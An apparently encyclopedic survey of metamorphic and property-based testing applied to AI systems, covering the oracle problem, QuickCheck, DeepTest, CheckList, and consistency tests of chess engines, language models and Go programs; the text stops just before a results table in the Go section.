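# Metamorphic and property-based testing of AI value estimates, world models and beliefs

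## Testing predictions when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing and property-based testing are two methods of checking software when nobody knows the correct output. A tester checks whether several answers relate to one another as they should, such as being equal, falling in a certain order or adding up correctly. Software engineers developed both methods around 2000 for ordinary programs, such as search routines and equation solvers. Researchers now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because these systems produce many estimates that nobody can check against a known answer, such as how good a chess position is or how likely a war is to break out next year.

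Developers usually grade an AI system with an outcome metric, such as accuracy, win rate or total reward, which measures its results against the truth or an opponent. A chess program with a high win rate must evaluate positions well on the whole, but its evaluation of any one position could be badly wrong with little effect on the win rate.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether the output is right. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide. For a payroll program, it may be a table of salaries that an accountant worked out by hand. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behavior from potentially incorrect behavior for a given input. The paper notes that without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the output.

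Sometimes a person can't tell whether a program's output is correct. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines and returns −0.5365 for sin 12. Hardly anyone can check that by looking, and a second program used to check it would need checking too.

The right answer is even harder to establish for trained models. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists four reasons for large language models, the systems behind chatbots: their outputs are open-ended, one input can have several acceptable answers, the context strongly affects the answer, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Human labelers may not agree on what "correct" means. For some predictions, even unlimited labor could not supply the right answer. A forecast has no known answer until the event, and when a program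 plays chess better than any human, no human can reliably grade its individual evaluations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studies both cases for this reason.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester can find faults in the sine program without knowing the sine of 12, because sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. The tester runs the program on 12 and on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

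That is a metamorphic test, and the law behind it is called a metamorphic relation. Such a relation must hold between the correct outputs for related inputs, even when nobody knows what those outputs are. The tester picks a source input (12), transforms it into a follow-up input (π − 12), runs the program on both and checks the relation. A computer can do all of this, so one relation can be used for any number of tests.

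Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They objected that testers usually made no further use of tests a program had passed, and proposed using those tests to create new ones. In one of their examples, a program that solves systems of linear equations has a planted mistake in the step that chooses which equation to use next. For a certain set of three equations, it returns the solution (0, 0, 1/3). This solution is correct, so substituting it back into the equations would not reveal the fault. The order of the equations cannot affect their solution, but when the second and third are swapped, the program reports that there is none.

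Another of their examples has no practical oracle, because it is hard to verify that a route through a large road network is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from one town to another must equal the shortest distance back, so a tester can swap the endpoints and compare the results. Chen and colleagues point out that this relation can fail when there are one-way streets, which can make the trip back longer. A tester who forgot this would get a false alarm, in which the test reports a violation but the program has no fault.

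### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the programmer states a general property and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented the first widely influential tool of this kind, for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes the property as a small piece of code that returns true or false. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. QuickCheck tests this on 100 random pairs of lists. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately got the order wrong in the property, the tool found a counterexample on its first attempt, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

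How much a random test reveals depends heavily on the generator, the part that produces the inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that tries to make two symbolic expressions match. It passed every test, but they then found that in over 95% of the relevant tests, one of the two expressions was a lone variable, which matches nearly anything. A generator written for the purpose reduced these trivial cases to between 20% and 25%.

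Random counterexamples can be large and hard to read. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to look for a smaller input that still fails, a step now called shrinking. Hughes (2020) demonstrates shrinking in *How to Specify It!* with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Once a random list breaks the claim, the tool removes elements and moves numbers toward zero as long as the list still breaks it. The result is almost always [0, 1], which contains nothing irrelevant to the failure.

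The technique is still in use, and language models increasingly do the programmer's part. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) instructs a model to study a piece of Python code, propose properties that the code is supposed to have, and write the tests. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) prescribes bug reports that still include the smallest failing input.

Property-based testing can search for inputs that break a metamorphic relation, which can be checked without an oracle. Hughes measured how well this combination works on eight deliberately broken versions of a search tree, a structure that stores values under sorted keys. Every bug broke at least one metamorphic property, though single properties missed many of the bugs. Exposing a bug took 56 random tests on average with a metamorphic property, but only about 6 with a property that compared the program with a simple reference version. Testing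 against a reference version is therefore much faster where one exists, but none exists for most of the AI predictions that matter here.

Hughes's first metamorphic property was also wrong. He stated that the order of two insertions into the tree makes no difference, but QuickCheck found a counterexample in which both insertions used the same key, so the later value replaced the earlier one. Such mistakes are common. Claessen and Hughes found that the errors their tests revealed were divided roughly evenly among the generator, the stated property and the program.

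### What a violation proves

Fluri and colleagues put all such tests into one form. Let x₁, x₂, … be inputs, and let y₁, y₂, … be the true outputs for them, which may be unknown. A rule consists of two conditions, P and Q, that a human can check:

If P(x₁, x₂, …) holds of the inputs, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold of the true outputs.

The tester finds inputs that satisfy P, collects the system's outputs, and checks whether they satisfy Q. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that Argentina will win the World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the probability that Argentina survives it must be at least 50%. If the model puts that probability at 40%, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong. The tester can't tell from this which one, and both may be.

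A single violation shows that a program has a fault, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would always pass the sine test. This is the simplest case of a consistent error, one that is wrong in a matching way on all related inputs. There are proofs of how much error can go undetected this way.

The relations fall into three families.

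An invariance test requires the output to stay the same under a change that should not matter. Suppose a model scores how positive a customer's message is, from 0 to 1. It gives one message 0.80, but replacing "Denver" with "San Jose" lowers the score to 0.55. If both versions have the same true score, the two errors must add up to at least 0.25, whatever that true score is, so at least one of the model's scores is off by 0.125 or more. The size of a violation therefore gives a lower bound on the size of the error.

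A monotonicity test checks that the output moves in the expected direction or stays the same when the input changes. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine. Adding a word to a query can only narrow it, so the number of results should not rise. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which passes the test. If the longer query had returned 5 million, at least one of the counts would have been wrong.

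A consistency test, in the narrow sense, checks whether several outputs jointly obey a rule. For example, the probability of rain tomorrow and the probability of no rain must sum to 1. If a model answers 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 1.1, so no probability distribution fits both answers. Probabilities are coherent if at least one distribution fits them all. Coherent probabilities can still be poor forecasts. A model that gives 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain in a desert passes the test, even though rain there is unlikely.

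Some relations need the first output to build the second input. The definition in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. On the road network, a tester can pick a town along the route the program returned, then ask for the shortest distances from the start to that town and from that town to the destination. The two must add up to the original distance.

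### From programs to trained models

Researchers had tried metamorphic testing on machine-learning classifiers by 2008. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied it to self-driving cars with a tool called DeepTest. They tested three neural networks that had done well in a public contest run by the online school Udacity. Each network takes camera images of the road and outputs a steering angle. Tian and colleagues ran the networks again on altered images, for instance with changed brightness, blur, rain or fog. Light fog does not change where the car should go, so the obvious relation is that the steering angle should stay the same.

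Taken literally, that relation would flag nearly everything, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. So they relaxed it. For each altered image the rule is

(human label − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE.

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. The human label is the steering angle recorded for the original image. The rule therefore needs a correct answer for each original image, but the altered images need no labels of their own.

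A higher λ reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. For simple changes such as blur and brightness, the tool reported 23,391 faults at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, using the same networks and images. At λ = 5, a network with a mean squared error of 0.06, which the team measured for one of the three, can miss the labeled angle by about 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1 before the tool reports a fault. This wide margin helps explain why Tian and colleagues counted only 130 false alarms when they checked by hand the 6,339 faults they reported at that setting. Checking only the reported faults can't show how many real faults the setting missed.

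They also dropped any simple change that raised a network's average error by more than a set amount. This filter removes large rotations, for which the right steering angle may be different. But it would also remove a harmless change that the network consistently handled badly.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) then brought this kind of testing to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool with three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one place name with another. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the prediction more positive. Only minimum functionality tests need correct answers, so the other two types can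 run on unlabeled text.

The tests found frequent failures in products already on sale. Google's sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when only a location changed. In 34.6% of cases, adding a plainly negative phrase made its score noticeably more positive. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon all failed at least 90% of the time. Such failures had not shown up in ordinary accuracy scores. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests of the "awful, but it wasn't" kind.

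Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList with the Microsoft team behind one of the services, which the team had already tested extensively. In about five hours, the team found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate trial, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those working unaided.

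The largest trial on chatbot-style models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). The researchers collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. But Terragni reports that when the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. Many of the false alarms arose because a paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, in which case the two answers should differ. Testers have to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, so these relations are less exact than mathematical ones.

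### Value estimates, world models and beliefs

DeepTest and CheckList examine a system's final answers, but the same kinds of relation also apply to the quantities behind those answers, such as value estimates and beliefs.

A value estimate is a system's number for how good a state, an action or an answer is. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, scores each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and it can choose well even when the value estimates behind it are wrong. Suppose two moves are truly worth 0.3 and 0.1, and a program rates them 0.9 and 0.5. A policy that picks the higher number still picks the right move, so the program's win rate doesn't suffer. A test that compares the estimates with one another might expose the error, for example if the program rates the first move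 0.9 but rates the same move in a mirror image of the position 0.2.

Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use it to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The reward model's scores are also value estimates, but the "true" value of an answer is usually determined by what people prefer.

A world model is a system's representation of how states follow one another. It may be explicit, as in a network that predicts the next frames of a video, or only implied by the system's outputs. For example, if a language model gives directions around a city, a tester can check whether all the directions could be correct on a single map, without knowing whether the network contains anything like a map.

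A stated belief is what a system outputs in reply to a question, such as "true" or "70%". An internally represented belief would be information inside the network that guides its outputs, whether or not any output states it. Researchers look for such information with probes, small models that they train on a network's internal activity. The two kinds of belief can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe on BERT identified names of people and places with 96.7% accuracy. Yet when they tested versions of BERT trained for particular tasks, swapping one name for another changed answers that should have stayed the same. The answers did not properly reflect information that was present in at least the original BERT.

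The metamorphic tests described so far check outputs, so they directly detect only contradictions between stated beliefs. The system may have two conflicting representations, one sound representation that it expresses badly under certain wordings, or nothing stable enough to count as a belief.

### When a difference counts as a fault

Even the sine test needs a tolerance, because a computer stores π only to a limited number of digits, and a correct program may return values for sin 12 and sin(π − 12) that differ in the last decimal places. With trained models the tolerance has to be much larger, and someone has to choose it. CheckList counted an invariance failure only when the prediction changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. DeepTest tied its tolerance to each network's usual error, which is convenient but allows networks that do worse on ordinary images to deviate more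 on altered ones. It makes sense to fix the tolerance before looking at the results, because changing it later could greatly change the number of failures. The counts for DeepTest ran from 23,391 down to 3.

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary from run to run. Zheng and colleagues note that details of the software and hardware can change the output even when the model is set to always pick the most probable word. A tester therefore has to know how much the answers to the same input vary before comparing answers to different inputs. If a model's probability for a single question varies between 0.55 and 0.65 across runs, a gap of 0.30 between two wordings of the question is evidence that the wording matters, but a gap of 0.05 is not.

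Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two averages of ten independent runs each has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/10), or about 0.022. A gap of 0.05 between the averages is more than twice that, which is some evidence of a real difference.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni checked how consistently failures recur by taking the 99,099 groups of related inputs that had failed in their large trial and running each nine more times. Most of the failures were stable: 62% of the groups failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. The other 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer, so a test that ran each group only once would have reported many faults that might not appear in the next run. The team did not re-run the groups that had passed the first time, some of which would presumably have failed in another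 run.

Random contradictions are still a problem. Fluri and colleagues hold that a model that often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be trusted in high-stakes settings, since its user generally sees one answer, not the average of ten. Averaging can remove random variation, but not a difference in answers that appears every time the wording changes.

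## Chess engines: position values under rotation, mirroring and forced moves

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell that certain pairs of positions must have the same value, even when no human can grade a chess program's evaluation of them. Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, two of the strongest chess programs (called engines), sometimes give such pairs clearly different values. How often this happens, and how much it matters, depends largely on how long the engine searches.

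### What an engine's evaluation means

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, but for most positions nobody knows which. Leela's evaluation, called q, is therefore an expected result:

q = P(win) − P(loss).

If Leela's estimates for the player to move are a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, then q is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Leela also estimates the probability of a draw, d, so the chance of winning can be calculated as (q + 1 − d)/2, which is 0.5 here.

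Stockfish gives its evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), normally from White's point of view. A score of 1.00 used to mean a one-pawn advantage. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means a draw is almost certain.

Both engines combine a quick evaluation of single positions, now usually by a neural network, with a search that looks ahead. The search tries moves and replies, rates the resulting positions, and works backward, assuming each side picks its best option. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then depth 2 and so on, where depth counts half-moves (one move by one player). A complete search quickly becomes impossible because a middlegame position often has 20 to 40 legal moves. Stockfish therefore drops most branches, searches others less deeply than the stated depth, and searches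 critical ones, such as checks, more deeply. The Stockfish FAQ estimates that at depth 50 the engine considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. As a result, it can miss a short checkmate that a complete search would find at a lower depth.

Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions to a search tree one at a time and mostly explores the moves that look best so far. The amount of search is usually measured in nodes, roughly the number of positions Leela has evaluated.

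### Four relations between positions

Fluri and colleagues tested four relations on both engines.

The forced-move relation covers positions with only one legal move, for example when a king is in check and has one square to escape to. Playing that move cannot change the outcome, because the player had no choice. Leela scores each position from the perspective of the player to move, so a score of 0.4 before the move must become −0.4 after it, when it is the opponent's turn.

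Board transformations rely on the symmetry of the board. Direction matters in chess only because pawns advance toward one end of the board and because castling, a joint move of king and rook, requires both pieces to be on their original squares. If a position has no pawns or castling rights, it must have the same value as the seven versions produced by rotating it by 90°, 180° or 270° or reflecting it across either axis or either diagonal.

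Color mirroring works for any position. It swaps the colors of all the pieces, flips the board top to bottom, and switches whose turn it is. The player to move faces the same problem as before, so the evaluation for that player must not change.

The recommended-move relation tests whether an engine's evaluation stays about the same after it plays the move it considers best, with the sign reversed for the change of turn. It should, because a position is worth as much as the best move in it. This holds only approximately, because uncertainty shrinks as the game proceeds. If Leela rates a position at 0.5 and the player wins 50 half-moves later, the estimate has to rise by an average of about 0.01 per half-move to reach 1, even if nobody makes a mistake. Fluri and colleagues put this drift at the order of 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and do not count such small differences as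 failures. The relation also assumes that the recommended move is best. If it is a mistake, the new evaluation may be correct even though it differs from the old one.

### How often Leela broke the relations

Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 400 nodes per position, which is still enough for superhuman play. They switched off the parallel processing that makes its output vary from run to run, so randomness explains almost none of the differences in its evaluations. For three of the relations, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so they tested board transformations on 200,000 randomly generated ones, each with eight pieces and the same set for both sides. They applied seven symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.

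The table gives the share of positions where evaluations that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

| Relation | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
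| Color mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5. In each case, at least one of the evaluations must be off by more than 0.25. A gap of 0.5 is the difference between a certain draw and a position that the player wins half the time and otherwise draws. The top row is not directly comparable with the others because it takes the worst of several comparisons and uses random positions, which are unlike those in master games.

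Leela's design largely explains the low rates for color mirroring. The engine stores the board as "own" and "opponent" pieces rather than White and Black (Chess Programming Wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*), so swapping the colors gives the network almost the same input. Because Leela would pass this test even if its evaluations were poor, the result mainly shows that the built-in symmetry works.

Rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After Black played that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate. The inconsistency revealed a real blunder that Leela would have played at that level of search.

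### More search and guided search

Leela was more consistent when it searched more nodes. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move test with between 1 and 3,200 nodes. With a single node, which leaves only the network's initial evaluation, 32.9% of the positions had a gap above 0.1 and 11.2% had one above 0.25. Those shares fell to 2.6% and 0.2% at 400 nodes, and to 0.5% and 0.03% at 3,200. Most of Leela's consistency on this test therefore comes from looking ahead rather than from the network itself.

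However, increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3, for gaps above 0.05, and 6.6, for gaps above 0.25. Across the settings with real search, the failures fell roughly as a power of the node count, with an exponent of −0.53 for the smaller threshold and −0.91 for the larger. If those trends continued, reducing the failures tenfold would take about 80 times as much search for gaps above 0.05 and about 13 times as much for gaps above 0.25.

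Random testing finds few large failures because they are rare, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and measures how much Leela's evaluation changes when each board is rotated by 180°. It then creates new boards by swapping pieces between those with the largest changes and making small random alterations, such as moving one piece to a neighboring square. After at most 20 generations, it starts again with fresh boards.

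Random search and the genetic algorithm each examined 50,000 positions, with 1,600 nodes per evaluation. Random search found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions (about five). The genetic algorithm found such gaps in 0.09% (about 45), and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. One of the repeats also found a gap above 1.0, which random search never did at this setting. However, only 8.9% of the genetic algorithm's positions had a gap above 0.05, compared with 15.0% for random search. The genetic algorithm's results are useful for learning how large the gaps can get, but not for estimating how often they occur in ordinary positions.

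### Two versions of Stockfish with equal strength

Fluri and colleagues ran the same four tests on Stockfish 15.1, which can evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older set of hand-written rules. They adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about even against Leela in a match of at least 1,000 games. The network version needed about 81,000 nodes and the hand-written version about 4.1 million. The table shows how often the gap exceeded 0.25.

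| Relation | Leela | Stockfish, network | Stockfish, hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Recommended moves | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Forced moves | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Color mirroring | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The comparison with Leela is biased against Stockfish. Leela reports a certain win only after finding a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish rounds up to 100% once its estimate is high enough, which makes its gaps larger. But the two Stockfish versions use the same scale, and the network version broke the relations between 1.6 and 3.4 times as often. Match results alone would not have revealed this difference, because the two versions were about equally strong.

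The likely cause is again the amount of search. When the team cut the hand-written version to 81,000 nodes, its failure rate rose to 4.5% for color mirroring and 12.4% for board transformations. With equal search, it was no more consistent than the network, and it did much worse on transformed boards.

### A critical replication

Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found considerable deviations for every relation they tried. Besides relations based on color mirroring, reflections and the recommended move, they used a monotonicity relation, which says that replacing a player's rook or bishop with a queen should not make that player's evaluation worse. This is nearly always true, but the new queen can stalemate the opponent, which makes the game a draw, so even this relation could occasionally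 cause a false alarm.

They compared two scores x and y, in centipawns, by both their absolute and their relative difference. A pair counted as a violation only if

|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ.

The second condition reflects how players read scores. Scores of 50 and 150 differ by 100 centipawns and have a relative difference of 0.5, and a player would consider them very different. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 also differ by 100, but their relative difference is below 0.05, and both mean the game is practically won.

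In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) first repeated the experiment unchanged and got nearly the same results. For color mirroring, 30.9% of the pairs were violations under strict thresholds (ε = 10, δ = 0.05) and 10.5% under loose ones (ε = 100, δ = 0.5).

Martin and colleagues then questioned the setup. Many of the positions were random arrangements, checkmate puzzles or endgames, some with so few pieces that complete tables of the right answers exist. The search depth was also only 10 half-moves, or five moves by each player. They interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, and all four considered depth 10 too shallow for any purpose. Some of the players go to depth 30 for serious analysis.

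On the original positions, increasing the search depth from 10 to 15 or 20 raised violations of color mirroring by 6.9 percentage points, averaged over the thresholds, and reduced violations of left–right reflection by only 1.9 points. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicted their hypothesis. But when they kept only the positions from real games, depth 20 reduced color-mirroring violations by 7.7 points on average. They also tested 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess at depth 20. Left–right reflection failed for 3.4% of these on average, and for almost none once ε was above 30 centipawns.

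An inconsistency can also appear and disappear as the search deepens. For one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave +0.66, a slight advantage for White. For the color-mirrored position, which should get −0.66 to match, it gave −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black. With medium thresholds, the pair passed at every depth from 12 to 19, failed at 20, and passed again at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues let Stockfish analyze 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each and found that the violations always stopped at some depth. A sample of 200 with a time limit can't establish their conclusion that such a depth exists for every position.

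### Why a mirrored board changes the search

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. When the board is mirrored, Stockfish does not list the moves in the mirrored order. In a textbook version of its search method, alpha–beta, the order affects the speed but not the final value. Stockfish's shortcuts allow the order to affect the value too, because how deeply it examines a move depends partly on what it has already examined. A different order can therefore lead it to examine different lines of play.

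They tested this explanation by changing the program to list the moves of a position and its mirror image in matching order. At depth 10, this completely removed the difference for 95% of the random positions that had one, and for 64% of the Lichess positions. At depth 20, it did so for only 10% of the random positions and 5% of the Lichess positions. If a remaining difference of less than 0.4 also counts as removed, move order explains about half of the differences at that depth.

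The largest differences at depth 20 occurred when Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one position but not in its mirror image. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and in 0.4% of those from Lichess. Matching the move order nearly eliminated the difference in about 60% of these Lichess cases, which leaves roughly 0.2% of the Lichess positions with a large, unexplained difference.

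### Whether a shallow inconsistency is a fault

Martin and colleagues consider the behavior "a feature, not a bug", because no line of the program is wrong and forcing a symmetrical move order would slow Stockfish down without helping it win more games. That is a good reason for the developers to leave the code alone, but it does not make the evaluations correct. Whatever caused the difference, the scores of +0.66 and −2.17 for the Carlsen position and its mirror image cannot both be right, so Fluri and colleagues' conclusion about violations still holds.

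A quick search is known to give only a rough score, so it makes more sense to treat a shallow inconsistency as a measurement of that error. The test gives a lower bound. For the Carlsen position, at least one of the two scores is off by 0.75 pawns or more. This is useful to people who read evaluations on a website, where the search may be fairly shallow. One of the players Martin and colleagues interviewed relies on a site that runs Stockfish at depth 18.

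At full playing strength, there is little evidence of serious faults in the engines. Leela showed no gaps above 0.75 on recommended moves when searching 3,200 nodes, and engines in serious games usually search far more nodes. Many of the large differences that remain in Stockfish probably occur in positions that one side is already winning. Martin and colleagues checked a sample of the unexplained cases by hand and found that they tended to have very high scores. Missing a checkmate in such positions may only delay the win.

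An inconsistency hurts an engine's results only when it leads to a worse move. The recommended-move test comes closest to measuring this because it checks the move the engine would play. At 400 nodes, about 120 of 400,000 recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. Some of those may have been good moves that Leela had rated wrongly beforehand, so at most 0.03% of the recommended moves were blunders of this size that the test caught. The test would miss a blunder that Leela still rated highly after playing it.

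### Language models as judges of chess positions

General-purpose language models can also evaluate chess positions, but far less consistently than chess engines. *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from late 2025, five of which answered without reasoning first. The models received each position as a line of text in FEN, the standard chess notation, which lists the board row by row, and had to return a score in centipawns from White's point of view, or no score if the position was illegal.

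Each test used 500 pairs of positions. One test paired a pawnless position with the same position rotated by 180°. Others paired a position with its left–right reflection, a position with its color-swapped version, or a position in FEN with the same position in plain English. A further test compared positions one move apart to see whether a model's score changed by as much as Stockfish's. The team also measured accuracy as the average distance between a model's scores and Stockfish's at depth 10.

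The first version of the paper, from December 2025, reported as a paradox that GPT-5.1 was among the most accurate models, yet its scores changed by more than 2,500 centipawns on average when the board was rotated, several times as much as those of some less accurate models. A revision in November 2026 withdrew that interpretation because the average included only pairs in which both answers were ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 gave such answers for 366 of the 500 rotated pairs, DeepSeek Chat for only 32. For most of the other pairs, the models claimed a forced checkmate or returned no score, so the average left out their worst failures.

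The revised paper counts a pair as consistent if the model gave two ordinary scores within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight or bishop. Pairs without two such scores count as inconsistent. The table's average gap covers every test except rotation.

| Model | Accuracy error (centipawns) | Average gap (centipawns) | Consistent under rotation | Consistent under reflection | Consistent under color swap |
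|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% |

Accuracy and the average gap rank the six models the same way, except for the order of the first two. The consistency tests therefore added little to the accuracy scores for ranking these models. However, six models is a small sample, and both measures draw largely on the same answers. Kimi's shares are also too low because many of its requests failed for technical reasons.

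Every model failed the rotation test, and many of the failures began with misreading the board. The six models declined to score 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those refusals, the model reported that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each color. Song and colleagues suspect that the models learned from game records that usually list Black's pieces first and White's last, an order that rotation reverses. The positions were also unusual, because the team made them by removing the pawns from randomly played games, so rotation may not be the only cause. The team ran each model only once on each input, so the study can't separate the effect of a transformation from ordinary variation between runs.

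The consistency tests exposed individual errors that accuracy on the original positions would have missed. In one color-swap pair, Stockfish gave −447 for the original and +425 for the swapped version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 for both, which was close to Stockfish's score for the original but favored the wrong side in the swapped version. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which are exact opposites, as the test requires, but only about a third as large as Stockfish's scores.

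## Go programs: position values after moves that should not matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Late in the game, much of the board clearly belongs to one player, and a stone placed deep inside such an area usually changes nothing. A program's estimate of who is winning should therefore stay about the same when a tester adds such a stone.

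*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this relation on four programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Like Leela Chess Zero, each combines a neural network with a tree search. The network outputs a value, here the probability that the player to move will win, and a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move. KataGo is by far the strongest and wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use the same amount of search.

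### How an examiner judges equivalence

The chess symmetries follow from the rules of the game, but the rules of Go don't say which added stones are harmless. Lan and colleagues leave this decision to an examiner, a program that is normally stronger than the one under test. They used KataGo with 800 simulations per position, a measure of search much like Leela's nodes. The examiner gives each position s a value V(s) between 0 and 1. A changed position s′ counts as equivalent if the same player is to move and

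|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.

The test adds either one stone or two stones of different colors, without changing whose turn it is. When it adds two, each stone must also pass the 0.1 limit on its own. Otherwise two important moves could cancel each other out, and a person would struggle to confirm that nothing had changed. All added stones must lie in areas that already belong to one of the players.

The extra stones can mislead the examiner too, especially when it uses the same network as the program under test. Lan and colleagues therefore give it the best move from the original position as a hint. The examiner also evaluates the changed position after that move, and they use this result if it is better for the player than the examiner's estimate without the hint.

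They looked for two kinds of failure. In a value failure, the program's estimate is within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change but differs from it by at least 0.5 afterward. In a move failure, the program switches from a sound move to one that lowers the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The old move must still be good in the new position, and the new move must be bad in the old one, so that a person can compare the two. In one example, KataGo correctly chose a move that killed a group of white stones. After two meaningless stones were added elsewhere, it saved four of its own stones instead and gave up much more territory.

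### Cutting down the search

An average game produced about 600,000 changed positions, too many to check each one with the examiner. Lan and colleagues saved time by working backward from the end of the game. A stone that matters late usually mattered earlier too, when less of the board was settled, so the examiner did not need to check it again.

They also ruled out most candidates with simple arithmetic. The examiner's values for equivalent positions differ by at most 0.1, so if the program's new estimate is at least 0.5 away from the examiner's value for the new position, it must be at least 0.4 away from the examiner's value for the old one. The old value is already known, so the tester can drop any candidate with a gap below 0.4 without running the examiner again. This removed more than 99% of the changed positions. Together, the shortcuts usually made the search over 100 times faster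 than checking everything.

### How often the programs failed

The table shows the share of 99 games in which Lan and colleagues found at least one failure by adding up to two stones. The programs used their networks without search.

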